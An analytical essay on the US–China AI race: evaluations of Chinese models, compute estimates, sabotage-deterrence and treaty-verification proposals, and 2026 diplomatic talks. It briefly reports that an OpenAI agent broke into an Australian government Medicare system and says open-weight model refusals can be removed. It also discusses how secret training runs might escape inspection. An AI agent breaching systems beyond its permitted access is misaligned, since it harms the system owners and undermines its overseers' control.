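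CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, so its method deserves a close look. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. But outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, and the overall score depends on CAISI's choice to weight five subject areas equally.

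The estimated lag depends on how different capabilities are weighted. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 overall, which put it about six months behind. In cybersecurity it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

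Small choices in the test set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A tester who doesn't know such details will underestimate a foreign model. For the capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, which required the companies' cooperation.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 caused a smaller repeat of the DeepSeek episode in July 2026. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported renewed doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

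Three days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models were unnamed, so readers could not tell whether the public had access to all of them. K3 may also have been closer to the American models in other skills.

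The company with the best Chinese model keeps changing. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best, and by the following spring DeepSeek had overtaken it. Analysts who watched only DeepSeek after January 2025 would have missed several of its strongest domestic rivals.

### What open weights reveal

Downloadable weights give testers more access than they get to most American products. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions, change the model during the test or block CAISI's access. Anyone can also retrain such a model to look for hidden abilities.

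The weights are also good evidence about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can remove any refusals it has. For an open-weight model, a test like this could provide part of the confirmation that OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires.

But the weights represent only one finished model, as it was when its maker published it. Outsiders cannot tell from them when training ended, what failed during development, or whether the company is using a stronger version. Some Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also keep certain leading models closed. CAISI calls DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated, rather than the most capable overall.

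Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare release dates, so they can be wrong if labs in one country hold models back longer than labs in the other. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released seven months earlier. If the American lab had used its model internally for three months before release and the Chinese lab for one, the Chinese lab reached that level nine months later. If those times were reversed, the gap would be five months.

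### What papers reveal

Chinese labs have published a good deal about their methods, and outsiders can check some of it with arithmetic. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token (the formula C = 6ND), that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second.

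That is about 17% of the H800's maximum speed for 8-bit calculations, which is plausible for a large training run. A figure above 100% would have made the claim impossible. The check supports DeepSeek's account of the final run but does not cover the experiments before it. Future checks of this kind depend on DeepSeek continuing to publish such details, which many American labs have stopped doing.

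### Counting chips

Analysts use chip counts to estimate what Chinese labs could train next. They usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both base the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. Peak speed is a rough guide, because memory, networking and software determine how much of it a lab can use.

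*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. With domestic memory alone, Huawei would then produce about 1/99 as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce about 11% as much. Even a very large underestimate of smuggled memory would therefore not change the conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

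Finished chips smuggled into China are much harder to count. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is working.

American export policy could change China's total computing power more than smuggling does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The Council used this figure to argue for keeping export controls, as others had used DeepSeek.

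Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. US rules limit the sale of advanced chips to China but do not cap cloud rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* identifies the amount rented as the main unknown. If cloud companies keep a total, they do not appear to share it with the US government. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

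The government could find this out more easily than it could locate smuggled chips, because many of the suppliers are American. ChinaTalk recommends requiring these suppliers to identify their customers, as banks must. It also hopes that the government already has a credible secret estimate.

### The Horinger estimate

In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much heat the visible units could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside could use.

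They left out one of the site's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings. Water vapour above a cooling tower showed that one of them was running. Coloured ghosting around the cooling fans in some images showed that the blades were turning. The table shows the rest of the calculation, which uses further details from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

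| Step | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of four buildings | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Capacity filled with servers | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the wider area | About 217 megawatts |
| Capacity already running | Signs of operation at three buildings | 170 megawatts |
| Chips running | Huawei's sales four months before each building opened | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
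| H100-equivalents | About 0.76 for each 910C, less for each 910B | 81,000 |
| Share of the largest site | SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much | 7% |

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the Colossus 2 figure were exact, Horinger would have between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Assuming that the buildings were completely full would raise the central estimate from 7% to about 9%. Satellite images cannot show which chips are in the racks, so that part of the calculation relies on estimates of what Huawei had sold by then.

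The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger would fall to about 3% of the record.

Horinger has only part of China's computing power. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed it. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s. That is more than eight times what was running at Horinger, but only about 60% of Colossus 2.

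Seven per cent may also be enough to train a strong model. If all of Horinger's chips were used to train one model at 17% of their peak speed, as DeepSeek's were for V3, they would perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A shortage of chips probably hurts Chinese labs more by limiting how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

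Unlike a Soviet missile launcher, though, a data centre has no fixed purpose, and Horinger seems to serve many different users.

### What intelligence agencies look for

The AI Action Plan also tells the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Department of Energy and the White House to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon must regularly compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. The Commerce Department is to work with intelligence officials to find diverted chips.

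Intelligence agencies could learn things that public methods miss, such as what an unreleased model can do, how a lab divides its chips, and whether Chinese leaders want to race. But a source inside a lab might exaggerate the lab's progress or know about only one project. The agencies' findings are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials know much more than Epoch AI does.

Leaked claims about Chinese AI need careful checking. One leaked transcript records remarks attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's hardware, DeepSeek's computing power and the future of Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* tests several of these claims against technical papers, public disclosures and supply-chain data. It also examines whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese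 chips, as Meituan says it did. Government analysts have to check the same kinds of claims with better sources, but perhaps with fewer people who have trained a large model.

Important findings also have to reach decision-makers quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a specialised body to track adversaries' AI progress as part of any government-run AI project. She suggests copying CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959, for urgent warnings about dangerous capabilities. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would not have helped in January 2025, because the relevant report had already been on the internet for a month.

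### What China can see of American labs

Chinese labs can study the American models that are on sale, even though Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of using the answers to train their own models. Anyone who collects that many answers also learns a lot about what the model can do.

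Chinese officials can also read what American companies and evaluators publish. Anthropic's December charts, for instance, include an index score for its best internal model. American analysts have no such figure for an unreleased DeepSeek model unless DeepSeek provides one. American data centres are also easier to track than Chinese ones, because Epoch AI can combine satellite images with building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies similar methods to the first Colossus site in Memphis, and a Chinese analyst could do the same.

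Some Chinese knowledge of American AI comes from theft. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems while he was working with Chinese firms. Court records do not include spies who were never caught, so the American public cannot know how much more China has learned this way.

A government can see what a foreign company is able to do and still misunderstand the company's relationship with its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. It warns that rivals may believe American labs are closely linked to the government even where those links are limited. A Chinese official who makes that mistake could take OpenAI's unreleased mathematics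 model for a secret weapon, when the US government may not have had access to it. Rendall and colleagues fear a worse outcome, in which each side misjudges the balance of power and enters a war expecting to win.

Chinese statements about the gap vary with the speaker. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that Americans had exaggerated his company's achievements and that its best chip was a generation behind. Two months later a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a reason to sound confident, because it sells chips to Chinese customers who might prefer Nvidia's, but it also has a reason to sound weak when Washington is considering new controls.

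Chinese researchers have often been more pessimistic. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening, and that its own model had less knowledge of the world because it had used less training compute. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be growing. His statement deserves more weight than a boast would, because Z.ai had sold shares to the public only days before and the admission could have hurt their price.

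China also limits what its experts can reveal. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might disclose confidential information. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits also mean that fewer Chinese researchers hear directly what their American colleagues think.

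Since 2020 companies have needed a Chinese government licence to export certain AI technologies, such as software that recommends content to individual users. The rules have not stopped labs from publishing model weights. If China restricted open releases, American testers would lose their best source of evidence and might know less about Chinese models just as those models became more capable.

### How many months behind

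Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026.

At the start of December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American one within 93 days on one index, but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another.

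| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | 93 days |

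Part of the spread comes from how analysts convert scores into time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 152 in April, and a Chinese model scored 150 in October. The gap is nine months if an analyst measures from the January model, six if from the April model, and seven and a half if from a line drawn between them. scaling01 prefers fitted lines.

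Faster progress at the frontier can also shrink the gap in months while the gap in points stays the same. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open models corresponds to eight points on its index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates, eight points would take almost seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about as far apart on the index, came out about eight months apart. The four-month figure therefore partly reflects how quickly the frontier has moved in 2026, and does not mean that Chinese models have halved the gap in ability.

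Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI several times. Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. In 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that China had already won the contest. Epoch AI's record contradicts both men. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding called China's prowess in AI an illusion and argued that fear of it was a poor reason to avoid regulation.

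Observers have both overrated and underrated Chinese labs. Schmidt's 2024 estimate of a two- or three-year American lead was too high, since the gap has never exceeded 14 months in Epoch AI's data. Observers seem to overrate Chinese labs when a new model arrives with flattering scores and underrate them when none has appeared for a while.

The remaining uncertainty is large enough to affect policy. If Chinese labs did not slow down too, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three quarters of a four-month lead, but less than two fifths of an eight-month lead.

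## Proposals for the United States and China to observe each other's AI projects

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to more than a year. Several proposals for avoiding a dangerous race depend on much more precise knowledge than that. Under one, each government would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Under others, inspectors would check compliance with an agreed limit, or the stronger country would convince the weaker one that it has nothing to fear.

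### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to air strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from seeking such dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

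Nuclear deterrence works if each side can detect an attack and strike back. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, requires each side to know more. Each has to know that a threatening project exists, where its chips and the copies of its model are, how close it is to the point that would trigger sabotage and, afterwards, whether the sabotage worked. The rival also has to believe that others can see all this, or it may gamble on a secret project.

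False alarms are a serious problem because forbidden projects should be rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that the rival has broken the rules, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of violations but also raise an alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only 27% of alarms would then be genuine, and a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a country that had kept to the rules. If the agencies demanded stronger evidence, the false alarm rate might fall to 1% and the detection rate to 60%. In that case 55% of alarms would be genuine, but the agencies would miss 40% of violations.

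A project that goes undetected also defeats the scheme, because sabotage has to come before the model is finished. After that, bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The time available may also be short, since OpenAI's internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem just eight days after its training began.

Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of the scheme, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), was that chips, buildings and electricity are poor guides to what a lab has achieved, and that aggressive spying to fill the gaps could itself start a conflict. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the scheme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They would draw the line at an attempt to have AI take over AI research, which they expect to be easier to recognise than superintelligence. They also think labs are too easy to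 spy on for such an attempt to stay secret.

METR's experience suggests that this line is hard to identify even with inside access. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records, METR's staff could only estimate how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. The defence also depends on labs having poor security, which they are trying to improve. Schmidt's record is another reason for caution, because he has both overrated and underrated Chinese AI.

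Researchers disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range of views and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Rendall and colleagues add that secret sabotage is dangerous because a state that does not know a rival has compromised its systems might enter a confrontation overestimating its own strength.

### What inspectors would check

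A verified limit would replace the threat of attack with an agreement, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a waiting period between models. Verification means checking that another party keeps the agreement without relying on its word. Inspectors would have to work roughly in the order shown in the table, because a perfect record of one data centre proves little if they don't know how many others exist.

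| What inspectors check | Tools available now | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made, imported and sold | Factory visits, customs and sales records | Smuggled chips, or chips bought before the count began |
| Location and size of data centres | Satellite images, site visits | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| Power use | Meters, images of cooling equipment | Which model is running |
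| Type of work the chips are doing | Operators' own logs; tamper-proof monitors are mostly undeveloped | Training disguised as service to customers |
| Finished models | Capability tests at a secure site | Models that nobody declared |

The first step, counting China's AI chips, is getting harder for the United States to take alone. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, while it built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American sales records don't cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. A complete count would require access to Chinese factories, and China would presumably want the same access to the companies that make and buy Nvidia's chips.

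Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what a lab's AI chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was handling. The lab would keep a full record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the record. If the lab had used one of those chips for an undeclared run, it would be unable to explain the chip's fingerprints.

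Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. A random check of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. If the run used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Checking declared chips cannot reveal a run on undeclared ones.

A hidden project could be fairly small. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 months, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the site used power as efficiently as Huawei's Horinger data centre, it would draw around 21 megawatts, about an eighth of the capacity running there. The chips would equal 7% of the median estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. If better methods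 tripled the value of each operation, the project could train an equally good model in under four months.

A long secret training run still has disadvantages. The project needs researchers, who might tell colleagues or family about it, and it could not run many experiments on so few chips. Its rivals would also keep improving if the agreement slowed progress without stopping it. Stealing a finished model would remove most of these difficulties, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The parties to any agreement would therefore have to protect the weights of permitted models from theft, as well as look for forbidden models.

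*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed, another might catch the cheating. But according to the paper, most of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though they probably work less well where an employee who reports a secret project risks prison.

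### How much to open up

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, examines a risk of inspection. A state has to reveal enough for its rival to detect cheating, but the same information may help the rival attack it or compete with it. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also be too dangerous to allow, the two states cannot agree to limit arms, even when both would prefer to.

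An inspection of Soviet missile sites in mid-1961 would have calmed American fears of a missile gap, but it would also have shown the US Air Force where to find all four Soviet launchers. Khrushchev's exaggerations protected a weak force but provoked an American build-up. A Chinese lab may have a similar reason to refuse visitors if it is either further behind or further ahead than Americans think.

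A rival that observes an AI project can also use what it sees to catch up. A description of a training method is useful to another lab, and a list of data centres is useful to someone planning sabotage. The table lists four designs for a deal between the two governments, with a rough guess at the share of new methods that would leak to outsiders under each.

| Design | What leaves the research sites | Methods that leak |
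|---|---|---|
| Near-total openness | Most code, experiments and training records, published at once | 67% |
| Filtered openness | Researchers, and reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
| Sealed research | Finished models only; researchers and auditors stay on site | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because the research stops | No new methods to leak |

The guesses come from supporters of near-total openness, who say that they are not security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

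In their preferred design, labs would do all research that needs large amounts of computing power on a few campuses watched by American and Chinese auditors. Other data centres could only run approved models for customers. The model weights would be kept under guard, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost 12 days to send. A public database would keep a copy of everything that left the campuses. A few pages describing a new training method could still be sent out in an instant, which the design intentionally allows.

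The supporters accept so much leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If the evidence is secret, officials have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Publishing it lets anyone look for mistakes in a lab's argument that its model is safe, and lets many more researchers work on the problem. Openness also gives labs little reason to develop models whose reasoning nobody can read, because every competitor would have the same technique the next day.

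That last argument assumes that no one is cheating. A covert project would receive two-thirds of everyone else's discoveries and publish none of its own. Supporters would respond by slowing the discovery of new methods, so that there is less to leak, but the scheme would then depend on another limit that inspectors have to check. They also concede that labs might avoid looking for dangerous behaviour if they had to publish whatever they found, much as OpenAI's long list of incidents made it look worse than labs that had searched less. They expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

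Filtered openness looks like a more realistic start. Auditors could examine a training record on site and report only whether the lab had kept to the agreed limit. METR already does something similar at Anthropic, but a government that distrusts the United States would not accept METR's findings and would want its own inspectors, or equipment that both sides had examined.

### Reassurance and joint projects

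Patell and Guest consider restraint, a step the United States could take on its own. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten the survival of other states even if AI gave America the power to do so. Unlike a pause, this would let American labs keep their lead. Patell and Guest tell critics who see restraint as a concession that its purpose is to spare the United States a very damaging war. They point out that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its ability to win a nuclear war.

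Reassuring an adversary may be easier than it sounds, because the adversary has several reasons to doubt that it is in mortal danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can provide decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States is about to obtain it, and a 40% chance that the Americans would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 10%. If American restraint cut the 40% to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%. This partial reassurance would be enough to avert a preventive attack if Chinese leaders would launch one only when the risk exceeded 8%.

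Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. First, breaking a public pledge would embarrass the United States, but embarrassment matters little compared with permanent dominance, so an aggressive government could make the same pledge and break it later. Second, intentions can change, for example when a new president takes office. Patell and Guest think a credible promise has to deal with both problems. Actions that would make it difficult or impossible to crush a rival would address both, but the mechanisms that might be most effective depend partly on technology that does not yet exist.

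One proposal for earlier use is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave. Anyone could read the specification, but a foreign government could not tell whether the other country's armed forces were using a model trained to follow it. Even this measure, which one country could take alone, would therefore eventually require some form of inspection.

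A joint project would provide more continuous evidence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Researchers from each country would see the code and know their foreign colleagues. If a government moved 200 leading researchers and a large stock of chips to a secret programme, people would notice they had gone. But everyone who worked there would also learn how to build the models, so a country that left the project could continue the work at home. The members would also still have to search for hidden chips.

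### When a state would rather pause

All these schemes assume that governments want restraint if they can trust each other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W is the advantage of winning. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1.

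Roussel and colleagues call the remaining term, σ, technological uncertainty, and describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in the equations, one of the two states always wins, and σ measures how much luck affects which one. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 equals a decisiveness of 10 and a σ of 0.2 equals 5. When σ is low, the speed gained by racing matters more.

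For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the prize (W) is 1 and the uncertainty (σ) is 0.1, states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If they consider it more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each wants to do what the other does, and Roussel and colleagues call this range the world of trust. More uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

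Observation matters most in the world of trust. A state that greatly fears catastrophe (C = 3) does better to pause if it sees at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. A state that fears catastrophe only moderately (C = 2) needs to see at least a 79% chance, so it needs better verification.

When the states are unequal, there is a fourth possible outcome besides racing, trust and an unconditional pause, in which one state pauses and the other races. This happens if W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, as before, but one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing gains. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races even if it has proof that the leader has paused, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

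Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's interest, and that suitable conditions may be closer than people assume. They cite opinion polls, expert statements, Biden's executive order and the new government testing institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. That evidence is now mixed, because Trump has revoked the order.

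The model also does not cover the case where states are unsure of each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2013 race model but only conjecture that such uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain. If the crossover that Emery-Xu and colleagues found at a decisiveness of about 6 also applies here, the conjecture may hold at σ = 0.1 but fail at σ = 0.2.

### The employees' letter and the talks

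On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the tools before a slowdown makes sense because governments have no tested way to check each other's training runs, and developing one could take years. The request also commits nobody to a pause. The signatories knew their own companies from experience, but most probably knew little more about Chinese labs than other outsiders did.

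Official talks have so far produced channels for communication but no limits on AI. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during recent trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit that week. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His position sounds slightly different from the one Trump described.

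The governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is trivial, but it shows that the two sides can describe even a short agreement differently.

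Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help with the last step of verification, where inspectors need to agree on what a test result means, but not with finding a hidden model.

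Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in decisions about major military operations. That promise is even harder to check than a limit on training, because a foreign observer would have to see inside the other side's command system. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

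The incident channel is the most practical result. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese government system, as OpenAI's did to an Australian one, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. American officials could also share only what their government knew. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and no federal law requires a lab to report such an incident to the US government.
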